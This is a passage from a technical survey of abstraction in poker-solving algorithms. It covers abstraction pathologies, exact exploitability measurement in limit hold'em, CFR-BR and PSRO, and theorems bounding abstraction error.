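Now refine the abstraction by giving column c back to the opponent. Choosing B too often now lowers the row player's guarantee in the abstraction, because B earns only 5 against c. The row player moves to where the lines for b and c cross, at $p = 6/11$, and expects $70/11$, or about 6.36. But in the full game the opponent can answer with d, and the guarantee is only $36/11$, about 3.27. Every equilibrium strategy of the coarser game guarantees more. The row player shifted towards A to guard against c, but A does worst against d, which was still missing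 from the abstraction. Restoring c without d made good strategies look worse than bad ones.

The other cause is giving the row player more actions. If the row player has only B and the column player only c, the row player must play B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the row player also has A, it switches to A entirely, because A wins 8 against c and B wins only 5. In the full game the column player answers with d, and the guarantee falls from 5 to 0. The extra action let the row player take advantage of an opponent who was weak only because of the abstraction.

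### Leaving the opponent unabstracted

Refining player 1's abstraction never makes player 1's equilibrium strategy more exploitable if player 2 has every strategy of the real game, written $\Sigma_2$. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be abstractions for player 1, where $\alpha$ refines $\beta$, and let $s_1^{\alpha}$ and $s_1^{\beta}$ be player 1's equilibrium strategies in the two abstract games. Waugh and colleagues prove that $e_1(s_1^{\alpha}) \le e_1(s_1^{\beta})$.

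The proof is short. The least that $s_1$ can win against any real opponent is $v^* - e_1(s_1)$, by the definition of exploitability. By the minimax theorem, an equilibrium strategy of the abstract game maximises its worst case over the opponents in that game, and here those are all the real opponents. So

$$v^* - e_1(s_1^{\alpha}) = \max_{s_1\in\Sigma_1^{\alpha}}\,\min_{s_2\in\Sigma_2} u_1(s_1,s_2) \;\ge\; \max_{s_1\in\Sigma_1^{\beta}}\,\min_{s_2\in\Sigma_2} u_1(s_1,s_2) = v^* - e_1(s_1^{\beta}).$$

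The inequality holds because $\Sigma_1^{\alpha}$ contains $\Sigma_1^{\beta}$, and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. Subtracting $v^*$ and changing signs gives the result. If the opponent is abstracted too, the minimum covers only some of the opponent's real strategies, so the solver no longer optimizes against the true worst case.

In the matrix game with all four columns, a row player restricted to B guarantees 5, and adding A raises this to $16/3$. In the last column of the Leduc table, exploitability likewise never rises as the first player's abstraction gets finer, and for cards it falls from 219.3 to 55.2.

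*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) points out that solving against an unabstracted opponent gives the least exploitable strategy that the player's abstraction can represent. We can therefore separate the error caused by the player's own abstraction from the error caused by abstracting the opponent. A first player who merges jack and queen is exploitable for at least 69.0 mb/h. With the same strategies available, that player was exploitable for 272.2 mb/h when the opponent was abstracted in the same way. So about three quarters of that figure came from modelling the opponent badly, and a quarter from the player's inability to tell jack from queen. The gap is wider when bets are abstracted, at 5.7 against 238.0 mb/h, though translation probably accounts for some of it, since a player trained against the full game has prepared a response to every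 bet size.

The theorem is hard to apply because the solver has to represent one player's side of the real game in full, which in a large game is usually about as impossible as representing both. Waugh and colleagues expected the theorem to be practical only when one player has far fewer choices than the other. An algorithm called CFR-BR later made the calculation feasible in limit hold'em. The theorem also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen and done. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, note that the mainstream card abstractions for hold'em discard earlier rounds, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

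### Different abstractions for the two players

Designers normally give both players the same abstraction, partly for convenience, since one solution then supplies the strategies for both seats. Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, tried every combination of three card abstractions in limit hold'em. The abstractions sort hands into 5, 8 or 12 buckets in each round, according to how likely a hand is to win and how much it might improve. Their exact exploitability figures, in mbb/g, are:

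| Player's own buckets | Opponent: 5 | Opponent: 8 | Opponent: 12 | Opponent unabstracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317.1 | 283.4 | 234.4 | 122.4 |
| 8 | 379.7 | 312.8 | 255.8 | 101.3 |
| 12 | 435.8 | 378.9 | 289.2 | 87.3 |

In every row, a finer model of the opponent lowers exploitability. A finer abstraction for the player raises exploitability in each of the first three columns and lowers it only when the opponent is unabstracted. This fits the second cause in the matrix game: a player with more options than the opponent model learns to beat the model. The three bucketings don't nest inside one another, so the table compares abstractions of different sizes rather than strict refinements. Bard and colleagues still describe these results as the first pathologies found outside a toy game.

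When both players used the same abstraction, exploitability did fall steadily as the abstraction grew, from 317.1 to 312.8 to 289.2. But this approach used memory inefficiently. Twelve buckets for each player took 4.7 gigabytes, while five for the player and twelve for the opponent took 2.4 gigabytes and gave an exploitability of 234.4.

The ranking is nearly reversed in matches. Bard and colleagues played 200 million hands between each pair of strategies. The strategy with 12 buckets for itself and 5 for its opponent was the most exploitable, yet it won an average of about 19 mbb/g against the nine strategies with abstracted opponents, level with the best result. The least exploitable strategy, with 12 buckets and an unabstracted opponent, lost to those nine by 11.5 mbb/g on average. It even lost narrowly to the strategy with 5 buckets for each player. A designer with limited memory should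 therefore use it to refine the program's own abstraction if the goal is to win matches, or the opponent's if the goal is to limit worst-case losses.

Bard and colleagues also trained strategies partly to exploit one flawed opponent. Some of these strategies were less exploitable in the real game than the equilibrium strategy of the same abstraction. Bard and colleagues could not explain this result, and it may depend on the opponent they chose, but it is another sign that an abstraction's equilibrium is not necessarily the least exploitable strategy the abstraction allows.

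### The same problem when strategies accumulate

Algorithms that add strategies round by round also solve a sequence of growing games, and their solutions can become more exploitable along the way. One of them, double oracle, keeps a list of strategies for each player, finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists, and then adds each player's best response from the full game.

*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies per player. Double oracle starts each player with only the first strategy. A best response wins 1 from it, so exploitability summed over the players is 2. Once both players have added the second strategy, the restricted equilibrium uses only that strategy. But the third strategy, which neither player has added yet, wins 2 from the second, so the total rises to 4. Double oracle reaches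 a Nash equilibrium if it runs to the end, which in the worst case means adding every strategy. Before that, exploitability may increase arbitrarily, according to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022).

This matters for large games because researchers stop training early. PSRO is a version of double oracle that finds its best responses by reinforcement learning, and researchers have used methods based on it for StarCraft and Stratego. McAleer and colleagues propose restricting only one player at a time and leaving the opponent free to use any strategy in the game. In their example, both players then mix the first two strategies in proportions of 2 to 1, which brings the total down to 4/3. They prove that exploitability never rises from one round to the next, using essentially the same argument as Waugh and colleagues. The restricted player's list of strategies only grows, and the minimum is always taken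 over every strategy the opponent has in the full game. The proof needs exact best responses, so the guarantee does not hold with learned ones, although in their experiments exploitability tended not to rise.

### How common are pathologies?

The competition record is weak evidence on this question, as match results generally are. Waugh ran a tournament among 25 Leduc strategies, most of them from the card abstractions, and exploitability had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by total winnings. When he ranked the strategies by repeatedly eliminating the one in last place, the correlation was 0.30. The exact equilibrium strategy lost to nobody but came fourth in total winnings. A strategy exploitable for 620 mb/h, more than a strategy that always folds, finished twelfth.

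Waugh's explanation is that the strong programs weren't designed to exploit opponents, so they gained only from actions that are mistakes whatever the other player does. Larger abstractions tend to produce fewer of these mistakes. One strategy, solved with full information for the player and a coarser view for the opponent, was exploitable for 388 mb/h, but an opponent playing a true equilibrium strategy could gain only about 14 mb/h from it, so the strong programs would gain little from the weakness.

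Exact measurements are more informative, but their results are mixed. Waugh and colleagues found pathologies without constructing the game or the abstractions to produce them, and expected them to be common in larger poker games too. Fu and colleagues call them rare. The Leduc table contains nine single steps that refine both players' abstractions in the same way, and two of them raise exploitability. This is a small sample from two versions of one game, but it shows that a larger abstraction can't be assumed to be safer.

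Newer experiments mostly favour refinement. Fu and colleagues used a 40-card game with three betting rounds, and compared a card abstraction that discards information from earlier rounds with a refinement that keeps it. The refinement increases the number of hand classes in the last round from 3,957 to 51,228. It was less exploitable whether the opponent was unabstracted or both players used the same abstraction.

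Li and Huang (2026), in *Abstraction Agent*, measured exploitability exactly in two no-limit hold'em endgames with one card still to come. They grouped hands into buckets by expected chance of winning. As the number of buckets rose from 20 to 50 to 100, exploitability fell from 3.4% to 1.9% to 1.0% of the pot in one endgame, and from 10.9% to 5.9% to 2.6% in the other. Exploitability also fell at each step with a second method, which used a language model to propose features of the hands.

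Li and Huang's results also suggest that which hands are merged can matter as much as the number of buckets. When they grouped hands by both their average chance of winning and how much their prospects could change, 50 buckets gave an exploitability of 0.5% of the pot in the first endgame and 2.5% in the second. Grouping by average chance alone took 100 buckets to match the 2.5% and didn't reach the 0.5%.

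## Exact measurement in limit hold'em

Until 2011, nobody had measured the exploitability of a serious program in a poker game that people play competitively. The standard best-response calculation visits every state of the game, and limit hold'em has about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> of them. Johanson and colleagues found a way to calculate the same result in about 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

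An exact measurement of exploitability is both a lower and an upper bound, so it accounts for every counter-strategy, including those nobody has thought of.

### Four ways to save work

The standard calculation works through the responder's possible hands one at a time, and for each it needs the probability that the opponent reached this point with each possible hand. These probabilities are the same whether the responder has two kings or two queens, because the opponent can't see the responder's cards and plays the same way against both.

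Johanson and colleagues' algorithm walks through the public states, which are defined by the shared cards and the bets. At each one, it carries forward a list of probabilities for the opponent's possible hands, up to 1,326 of them, and passes back a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. Where the responder acts, the algorithm picks the best action for each hand separately. Where the opponent or chance acts, it adds up the value lists from the branches below.

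In the three-card game, player A's equilibrium strategy bets J, Q and K with probabilities (1/3, 0, 1). B can use these same probabilities to evaluate every hand. With K, calling is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and folding −1/3, so B calls. With J, calling is worth −2 and folding −1, so B folds. With Q, both are worth −4/3. B's best values when A bets add up to −5/3. A checks with probabilities (2/3, 1, 0), and B's values are then −1 with J, 2/3 with Q and 5/3 with K, which add up to 4/3. The sum of the two totals is −1/3, and dividing by the six possible deals gives −1/18. B's best response therefore loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, and A's exploitability is zero.

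Looking up a program's action probabilities is slow when its strategy fills many gigabytes of disk. The public walk does each lookup once instead of up to 1,326 times, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

The second saving comes at the showdown. Once all the shared cards are dealt, each player can hold 1,081 different hands, and comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. Because the result depends only on which hand is stronger, the algorithm can instead sort the hands by strength and keep running totals of the probability that the opponent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. To move to the responder's next hand, it only shifts two markers in the sorted list.

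The opponent can't hold a card that the responder has, so the algorithm subtracts the probability of every opposing hand that contains either of the responder's cards. It then adds back the probability of the hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. This gives the same result as comparing every pair of hands, and the calculation runs 7.7 times faster.

Suits have no ranking in poker, so many deals are equivalent. The first three shared cards, called the flop, have 22,100 possible combinations but only 1,755 types. If the program under test plays equivalent deals the same way, the algorithm can examine one deal of each type and weight it by the number of deals of that type. This makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller.

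Finally, the calculations for different flops are independent, so different processors can work on them at the same time. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, so with 1,755 flops and two seats, there are 24,570 separate subgames, each taking about four and a half minutes. Running them in parallel reduces the wait from months to a day, although the total work stays the same.

As a check, the figure for a player who always raises matched one that a poker forum member had worked out independently in 2007.

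### The competition programs of 2010

Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with help from the programs' authors. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) later added the entrants' results against PULPO, one of the two event winners. All figures are in mbb/g, and the match results have 95% confidence intervals.

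| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Result against PULPO | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 2 ± 4 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 9 ± 4 | 141.4 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 1 ± 5 | 237.3 |
| Rockhopper | – | 7 ± 5 | 300.0 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | −32 ± 6 | 318.5 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | – | 399.4 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | −125 ± 5 | 421.9 |

Rockhopper won the event that eliminates the weakest program each round. Four other programs came within 9 mbb/g of it in direct play, but the exploitability of these five programs ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's program.

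None of the other six programs beat Rockhopper, so their matches gave no lower bound above zero on its exploitability, which is 300 mbb/g. Littlerock's loss to PULPO gives a lower bound of roughly 120 mbb/g on its exploitability, but the true figure is more than three times as high.

PULPO won the other event, which ranks programs by total winnings, even though it was the second most exploitable of the seven. It always takes the same action in the same situation, which makes it predictable but helps it against weak opponents. It won 125 mbb/g against Littlerock, while Rockhopper won only 77.

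Alberta's Polaris, which narrowly defeated professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, was also highly exploitable. A best response would win between 227 and 264 mbb/g against each of the five strategies Polaris switched among during play, roughly five times the margin a professional aims for. Johanson and colleagues thought, however, that an opponent who didn't know a program's complete strategy was unlikely to win as much as a best response does.

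The least exploitable program sometimes wins. Of the four 2012 entrants that Johanson measured, the limit version of Slumbot was the least exploitable, at 90.9 mbb/g, and it won both events.

### Larger abstractions at full scale

Exact measurement also let researchers look for abstraction pathologies in a full-size game. Alberta's programs became steadily less exploitable as the group solved larger abstractions. For Polaris, an equilibrium of an abstraction with 115 million information sets was exploitable for 266.8 mbb/g, and an equilibrium of an abstraction with 266 million was exploitable for 235.3 mbb/g. The group's 2011 program used 5.8 billion information sets and was exploitable for 104.4 mbb/g. The group also improved how it sorted hands into buckets over these years, so size doesn't account for the whole improvement.

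In separate experiments, Johanson and colleagues varied only the size of the abstraction for each of four sorting methods. With every method, exploitability fell as the abstraction grew. In two of the comparisons, the larger abstraction was a strict refinement that split each of five or six buckets in two, and exploitability fell slightly in both.

They concluded that pathologies are not common in the types and sizes of abstraction used for limit hold'em, but Bard and colleagues later found some in the same game using different abstractions for the two players.

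One result did resemble those from Leduc hold'em. To give Polaris a more aggressive style, its designers had solved versions of the game with altered payoffs, such as an extra 7% for the winner. The resulting strategies were slightly less exploitable in the real game than an equilibrium of the unaltered abstraction. In a smaller abstraction, a 4% bonus lowered exploitability from 267.2 to 261.2 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may mask some of the errors that abstraction causes.

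### Overfitting to the abstraction

If an abstraction's equilibrium isn't its best strategy, getting closer to that equilibrium may make a strategy worse. In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) tracked CFR as it solved two abstractions, each with 57 million information sets. The first sorted hands into 10 buckets per round and kept information from earlier rounds, while the second used 9,000 buckets per round but discarded that information.

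In the first abstraction, real exploitability fell to 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes on a 48-core computer. It then rose slowly to 305, even though the strategy's exploitability within the abstraction was still falling. In the second abstraction, real exploitability reached a low of 241 within the first hour and then rose to 289.

Johanson and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model whose predictions on new data get worse as it fits its training data more closely. A plausible explanation is that CFR first removes crude mistakes, which lose money in both games, and then increasingly takes advantage of the opponent's inability to tell certain hands apart, a limitation that a real opponent doesn't have.

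This matters for upper bounds because designers can easily measure how far a strategy is from equilibrium within its abstraction. Johanson later ran CFR for four days on each of six abstractions that remembered earlier rounds. He says that is enough in practice to come within 1 mbb/g of equilibrium inside the abstraction. In the real game, the six strategies were exploitable for 282 to 336 mbb/g. Stopping early would help a little, but a designer who can't measure real exploitability doesn't know when to stop.

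### CFR-BR

Waugh and colleagues had proved that abstraction pathologies disappear if the opponent is unabstracted. Overfitting disappears too, because moving closer to equilibrium then directly reduces real exploitability. But running CFR for an unabstracted opponent in limit hold'em would take 140 terabytes of memory.

The CFR-BR algorithm avoids storing that opponent. One player uses an abstraction and learns by CFR. In each round of training, the other player uses a best response, computed in the real game, to the learner's current strategy.

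To see why this works, let $\Sigma_1'$ be the strategies that the learner's abstraction allows, and $\Sigma_2$ all the opponent's real strategies. In round $t$ the learner plays $s_1^t$ and the opponent plays the best response $s_2^t$. After $T$ rounds, the learner's average strategy $\bar{s}_1$ satisfies

$$\min_{s_2\in\Sigma_2} u_1(\bar{s}_1,s_2) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(s_1^t,s_2^t) \;\ge\; \max_{s_1\in\Sigma_1'}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_1(s_1,s_2^t) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \max_{s_1\in\Sigma_1'}\min_{s_2\in\Sigma_2} u_1(s_1,s_2) - \varepsilon.$$

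The first inequality holds because a single counter-strategy can't do better against all the learner's strategies than a separate best response to each. The second is CFR's guarantee that the learner does almost as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The third holds because no opponent can make a strategy do worse than its worst case. The exploitability of the learner's average strategy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that the abstraction allows.

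The error is $\varepsilon = \Delta|I_1|\sqrt{|A_1|}/\sqrt{T}$, where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|I_1|$ is the number of information sets in the learner's abstraction, $|A_1|$ is the largest number of actions at any of those sets, and $T$ is the number of rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the error.

A full best response takes 76 processor-days to compute, which is far too slow to repeat in every iteration. The practical version randomly deals the shared cards for the first part of the game, computes a best response only for the rest, and then discards it. In the first part, the opponent learns by CFR like the other player. If the split comes after the second betting round, the opponent's side needs only about one gigabyte of memory on a 48-core computer. The guarantee for this version holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

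Johanson and colleagues first checked the method on a two-round version of hold'em that they could also solve with an unabstracted CFR opponent. With a five-bucket abstraction, ordinary CFR ended at 144 mbb/g. CFR with an unabstracted opponent reached 81, and so did CFR-BR. They then applied it to the full game. Exploitability is again in mbb/g:

| Abstraction in limit hold'em | Information sets | Ordinary CFR | CFR-BR |
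|---|---|---|---|
| 2 buckets per round | 96,056 | – | 218.5 |
| 3 buckets per round | 476,934 | – | 175.8 |
| 10 buckets per round | 57 million | 305.0 | 92.6 |
| 9,000 buckets, earlier rounds forgotten | 57 million | 289.3 | 60.7 |
| Alberta's 2011 competition abstraction | 5.8 billion | 104.4 | 41.2 |

The 9,000-bucket abstraction contained a strategy exploitable for about 61 mbb/g, but CFR produced one exploitable for 289 mbb/g. Abstracting the opponent caused roughly four fifths of that exploitability, a similar share to that in Leduc hold'em. The two-bucket strategy fits on a floppy disk and is less exploitable than five of the seven 2010 competition programs in the earlier table.

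CFR-BR also gives designers a better way to compare abstractions. Johanson reports two of nearly equal size that looked equally good under ordinary CFR, with exploitabilities of 283 and 282 mbb/g, but differed under CFR-BR, at 84 and 65.

The less exploitable strategies again did worse in matches. The CFR-BR strategies lost to ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstraction, by about 25 mbb/g with 10 buckets and about 18 with 9,000. They also did worse than the CFR strategies against Alberta's 2011 program.

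The Alberta group hoped to reduce exploitability to 1 mbb/g, which it would have counted as solving the game. In 2012 it ran CFR-BR on an abstraction that merged only equivalent hands in the first three rounds, using about two terabytes of memory and 1,024 processor cores. The strategy's exploitability fell to 26.6 mbb/g, but it was improving very slowly, which convinced Johanson that an abstraction of that size would not be enough. The group's later program Cepheus reached the goal without abstraction.

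### Why the method stops at limit hold'em

The software from *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* can now compute exploitability exactly in under two minutes for games with millions of information sets. But no-limit hold'em is too large for this, and faster computers won't change that soon.

The savings described above mostly concern the cards, but no-limit poker is so large because of its betting. By Johanson's count, players in limit hold'em can face a decision after 6,378 betting sequences. In the largest no-limit competition game, the number is about 10<sup>151</sup>. These sequences are public, so even a walk that handles all the private hands together must visit every one. CFR-BR has the same problem because it needs best responses that cover all the bets.

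Johanson proposed a miniature no-limit game, with 20 cards, two betting rounds and 20-dollar stacks, for testing betting abstractions exactly. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), Lisý and Bowling computed only a lower bound on exploitability for the full game, using a simple counter-strategy called local best response. Researchers still use local best response, for example in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026).

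A program that computes its moves during play has no table of action probabilities to read, so measuring its exploitability exactly would require running it at every information set. Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> information sets after merging equivalent suits, so at one second each this would take over 400,000 years on one machine.

*Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) describes this approach as too computationally demanding even for the small games in its experiments. Running the program once per public state was feasible in those games, because one run covers all the private hands. If the program uses random sampling, its strategy differs from run to run. Averaging the exploitability of separate runs is pessimistic, because it assumes the opponent knows the program's random numbers. The paper instead averages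 the strategies and measures the exploitability of the result.

Even a complete table can be misleading if the program's moves depend on earlier games. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a guessing game. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails. A public coin flip then puts player 2 in one of two situations, and player 2 picks heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the picks match. Player 2 can't be exploited if its probabilities of picking heads in the two situations average one half.

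Now suppose player 2 is a program that picks heads in whichever situation it meets first and tails in the other, then repeats those choices. Querying it in both situations gives heads for one and tails for the other, a strategy with zero exploitability. But the program always picks heads in its first game, so an opponent who also picks heads is certain to win that game. No fixed strategy describes the program's behavior, because its choice in each situation depends on which one it meets first.

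Šustr and colleagues propose measuring such programs by their average result over a series of games against the worst possible opponent. This average is even harder to compute, because the opponent's decision tree grows exponentially with the number of games. The problem also affects real algorithms. Online Outcome Sampling, which searches during play, was presented as guaranteed to approach equilibrium with enough search time, but Šustr and colleagues found that an adversary could exploit it heavily in two small games.

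## Theorems that bound the error of an abstraction

Measuring exploitability exactly requires a pass through every public state, and no-limit hold'em has far too many of them. A theorem could instead bound what any counter-strategy can win, based on how closely an abstraction's payoffs and probabilities match those of the real game. A designer who showed that the match is close would then have an upper bound on exploitability without computing a best response.

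Most of these theorems show that the abstraction's solution is an ε-equilibrium of the real game, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' possible gains add up to the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities, so that sum is at most 2ε and the average exploitability is at most ε.

### Merging hands at no cost

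The ideal value of ε is zero. In 2007 Gilpin and Sandholm showed how to achieve it in what they called games with ordered signals. In these games the players' actions don't affect the random deal of the cards, everyone sees every bet, and a ranking of the hands decides the showdown. Poker games like hold'em fit this description.

Their method works backwards from the end of the game. It can merge two final hands if they have the same payoff against every opposing hand, and two earlier hands if the cards still to come turn them, with equal probability, into hands that can merge with each other. In hold'em this mostly means ignoring the names of the suits. Before any shared cards appear, for example, the ace and king of hearts are worth exactly as much as the ace and king of spades.

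An equilibrium of the merged game is also an equilibrium of the real one, and suits are a simple example. Suppose a strategy treats all suits alike, but its opponent has a best response that does not. Renaming the suits in that response gives another that wins exactly as much, because neither the fixed strategy nor the payoffs change. An opponent who picks one of the 24 ways to rename the four suits at random before each hand still wins the same amount, and this mixture treats the suits alike. So the merged game already includes a best response, and a strategy that nobody can exploit there cannot be exploited in the real game either.

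Gilpin and Sandholm used lossless merging to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a poker game with one private card per player, two shared cards and a tree of more than 3.1 billion nodes. The savings are too small for full hold'em. According to Fu and colleagues, merging equivalent suits reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169, and the 25,989,600 combinations of private cards and flop to 1,286,792, but it leaves about 2.4 billion hands in the last round. Because there are only 24 ways to rename the suits, this kind of merging can reduce the number of hands by at most a factor of 24, and it doesn't reduce the number of bets.

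### Payoff errors and chance errors

A smaller abstraction has to merge hands that are not equivalent. Suppose first that only the payoffs differ, and that any combination of strategies earns player $i$ an average of $u_i$ in the real game and $\tilde u_i$ in the abstraction, with the two never more than $\delta$ apart. Let $s$ be an equilibrium of the abstraction, and let player $i$ switch from $s_i$ to some other strategy $s_i'$ while the others keep to $s_{-i}$. Then

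$$u_i(s_i',s_{-i}) \le \tilde u_i(s_i',s_{-i})+\delta \le \tilde u_i(s_i,s_{-i})+\delta \le u_i(s_i,s_{-i})+2\delta.$$

The middle step holds because no player can gain in the abstraction by deviating from its equilibrium. The payoff error counts twice because the abstraction may understate the deviation's payoff and overstate the equilibrium's. The argument also needs every deviation in the real game to have a counterpart in the abstraction, a requirement most practical abstractions have trouble meeting.

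In 2014 Kroer and Sandholm proved a bound of this type that also allows errors in the chance probabilities, for abstractions in which players forget nothing. Kroer and Sandholm (2015), in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, state a slightly tighter version:

$$\varepsilon = \max_i\Big\{2\varepsilon^R_i+\sum_{k\in H_i}\varepsilon^0_k W\Big\}+2\sum_{k\in H_0}\varepsilon^0_k W.$$

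The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\varepsilon^R_i$ is the payoff error for player $i$. At a leaf, it is the difference between the real payoff and the payoff of the matching leaf in the abstraction. Going up the tree, the error at a player's node is the largest error below any action, and the error at a chance node is the average over the outcomes. $\varepsilon^R_i$ is the result at the root.
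- $H_i$ is the set of levels of the tree at which player $i$ moves, and $H_0$ the set of levels at which chance moves.
- $\varepsilon^0_k$ is the chance error at level $k$. At a chance node, it is the sum of the differences between the real and abstract probabilities of each outcome. At an information set, it is the sum of the differences in how likely chance makes each position in the set. The theorem averages these over the level, whereas the 2014 version takes the largest.
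- $W$ is the largest payoff in the game, after adding a constant to make every payoff at least zero.

Chance errors build up with the length of the game, but payoff errors don't, because play ends at only one leaf. Each level adds its own chance-error term, which is multiplied by the largest payoff. In a no-limit game where each player has 200 big blinds, $W$ is 400 big blinds. If the abstraction gives a single coin flip probabilities of 51% and 49% instead of 50% each, the chance error is 0.02, and the flip adds 2 × 0.02 × 400 = 16 big blinds to ε.

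The theorem requires merged parts of the tree to have the same shape, with the same actions and corresponding information sets, and it has no term for differences in structure. A lossless abstraction meets this condition and makes every error term zero.

### Two merged kings

Suppose the king in the three-card game is red or black with equal probability, and only the player holding it sees its color. If a red king wins a showdown, the loser pays an extra 0.03 of a chip. An abstraction that treats every king as black is the original game.

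The chance errors are zero because merging the colours adds their probabilities correctly. One of the players holds the king in two thirds of the deals, and it is red in half of those. When the king is red, the payoff at a showdown is wrong by 0.03, so the payoff error at the root is 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.03 = 0.01. The theorem gives ε = 0.02.

The payoffs are simple enough that we can check the answer. Both players use the original equilibrium, in which A bluffs with one jack in three and B calls with one queen in three. In the modified game, A still can't gain by changing strategy, but B can. Calling with the queen now sometimes costs B the extra payment, so B does better by always folding it, which saves 1/1200 of a chip per hand. The theorem's upper bound is correct, but it is 24 times B's actual gain.

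Suppose an opponent has bet 200 chips and a player must call or fold with one of two equally likely hands. Calling wins 200 chips with the first hand and loses 200 with the second. Folding loses one chip. An abstraction merges the hands and gives calling its average payoff of zero. The true payoff of calling with either hand differs from that average by 200 chips, so the payoff error is 200 and ε is 400, the whole difference between winning and losing the pot.

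In this case the real loss is also large. The abstraction's solution calls with both hands, because calling breaks even on average and folding loses one chip. A player who could tell the hands apart would call with the first and fold the second, averaging (200 − 1)/2 = 99.5 chips. The bound is four times the true loss, and the designer learns from it only that the player can't lose more than the game allows.

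### Players who forget

The mainstream card abstractions for hold'em lack perfect recall because they discard information from earlier rounds to make finer distinctions in the current one. In games without perfect recall, finding an exact equilibrium is NP-hard, and CFR's usual guarantee no longer applies.

Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues proved the first general bound for this case in 2012. They required the parts of the tree below merged information sets to match in shape, in chance probabilities and in the sequence of decisions leading to each pair of matching leaves, but allowed the payoffs to differ. Running CFR on such an abstraction gives an approximate equilibrium of the real game, with an error that grows linearly with the number of information sets. In 2016 Kroer and Sandholm also allowed the chance probabilities to differ, and proved a tighter bound that grows linearly with the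 height of the tree instead.

The height matters less than the number of information sets because a player passes through only one information set per level. Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, derive a version from 2018 that makes this visible. When all the error comes from merging information sets, player $i$ can gain at most

$$\varepsilon_i \le \sum_{I}\pi^*(I)\,\big[c_I\,r(I')+E_I\big].$$

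The sum runs over player $i$'s real information sets $I$. The weight $\pi^*(I)$ is the probability of reaching $I$ when player $i$ plays a best response and the others keep their strategies. The merged set $I'$ contains $I$, and $r(I')$ is the player's largest regret there when the solver stops. The factor $c_I$ accounts for two situations that differ only in that all the stakes are larger in one. $E_I$ is twice the largest error that differences in payoffs and chance probabilities cause for any action at $I'$.

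At each level of the tree, the weights sum to at most one. If no $E_I$ exceeds $E$ and the solver's regret is zero, the total is at most $E$ times the number of levels at which the player acts. Without these weights, the bound would be much larger. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> information sets, so an error of one billionth of a big blind at each would add up to 319,000 big blinds.

The 2018 framework also gives an exact formula, which covers abstractions that earlier theorems excluded:

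$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon'+\big[M_i(s_i^*)-M_i(s_i)\big]+\sum_I\pi^*(I)\big[P_I(s_i^*)-P_I(s_i')\big].$$

Here $s_i$ is player $i$'s strategy in the $\varepsilon'$-equilibrium that the solver found for the abstraction, carried over to the real game, and $s_i^*$ is a best response in the real game. The term $M_i$ measures how much a strategy's payoff changes when we map the real game onto a version of the abstraction in which no player forgets anything. The term $P_I$ measures the further change from merging $I$ with other information sets, and $s_i'$ is the strategy closest to $s_i^*$ among those the merged sets allow.

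Earlier theorems covered exact equilibria of the abstraction, or strategies with bounded regret at every information set. This theorem was the first to cover any $\varepsilon'$-equilibrium, and the solver's error, $\varepsilon'$, is added to the rest of the bound. But the formula contains the best response $s_i^*$, and anyone who can compute that in the real game can measure exploitability directly. To get a bound in advance, Kroer and Sandholm again need assumptions about structure, although weaker ones than before.

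### Equal payoffs, unequal information

These assumptions about structure are necessary. Kroer and Sandholm construct a zero-sum game in which two information sets have identical payoffs and chance probabilities, yet merging them costs half a chip per hand.

The game has four equally likely deals, grouped into two pairs. Player 1 knows the deal and can either stop the game for a tiny payoff or let player 2 guess "left" or "right". Player 2 wins one chip for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess, but sees only which pair the deal came from. Each pair contains one deal where left is correct and one where right is correct, so the pairs look interchangeable.

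However, the tiny payoffs lead player 1 to stop in the first pair when the answer is "right" and in the second pair when it is "left". Play continues in half of the hands, and player 2 then knows the answer if they can tell the pairs apart. If they have merged the pairs, they can only guess, and they break even in those hands.

In poker, two hands may likewise have the same chance of winning when all opposing hands are equally likely, but different chances once the opponent's bets have made some hands more likely than others. Comparing payoffs and card probabilities can't reveal this difference, because it comes from the opponent's strategy. The exact formula accounts for the resulting loss because it includes the change in how often the opponent's play leads to each position.

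### A better bound with a worse strategy

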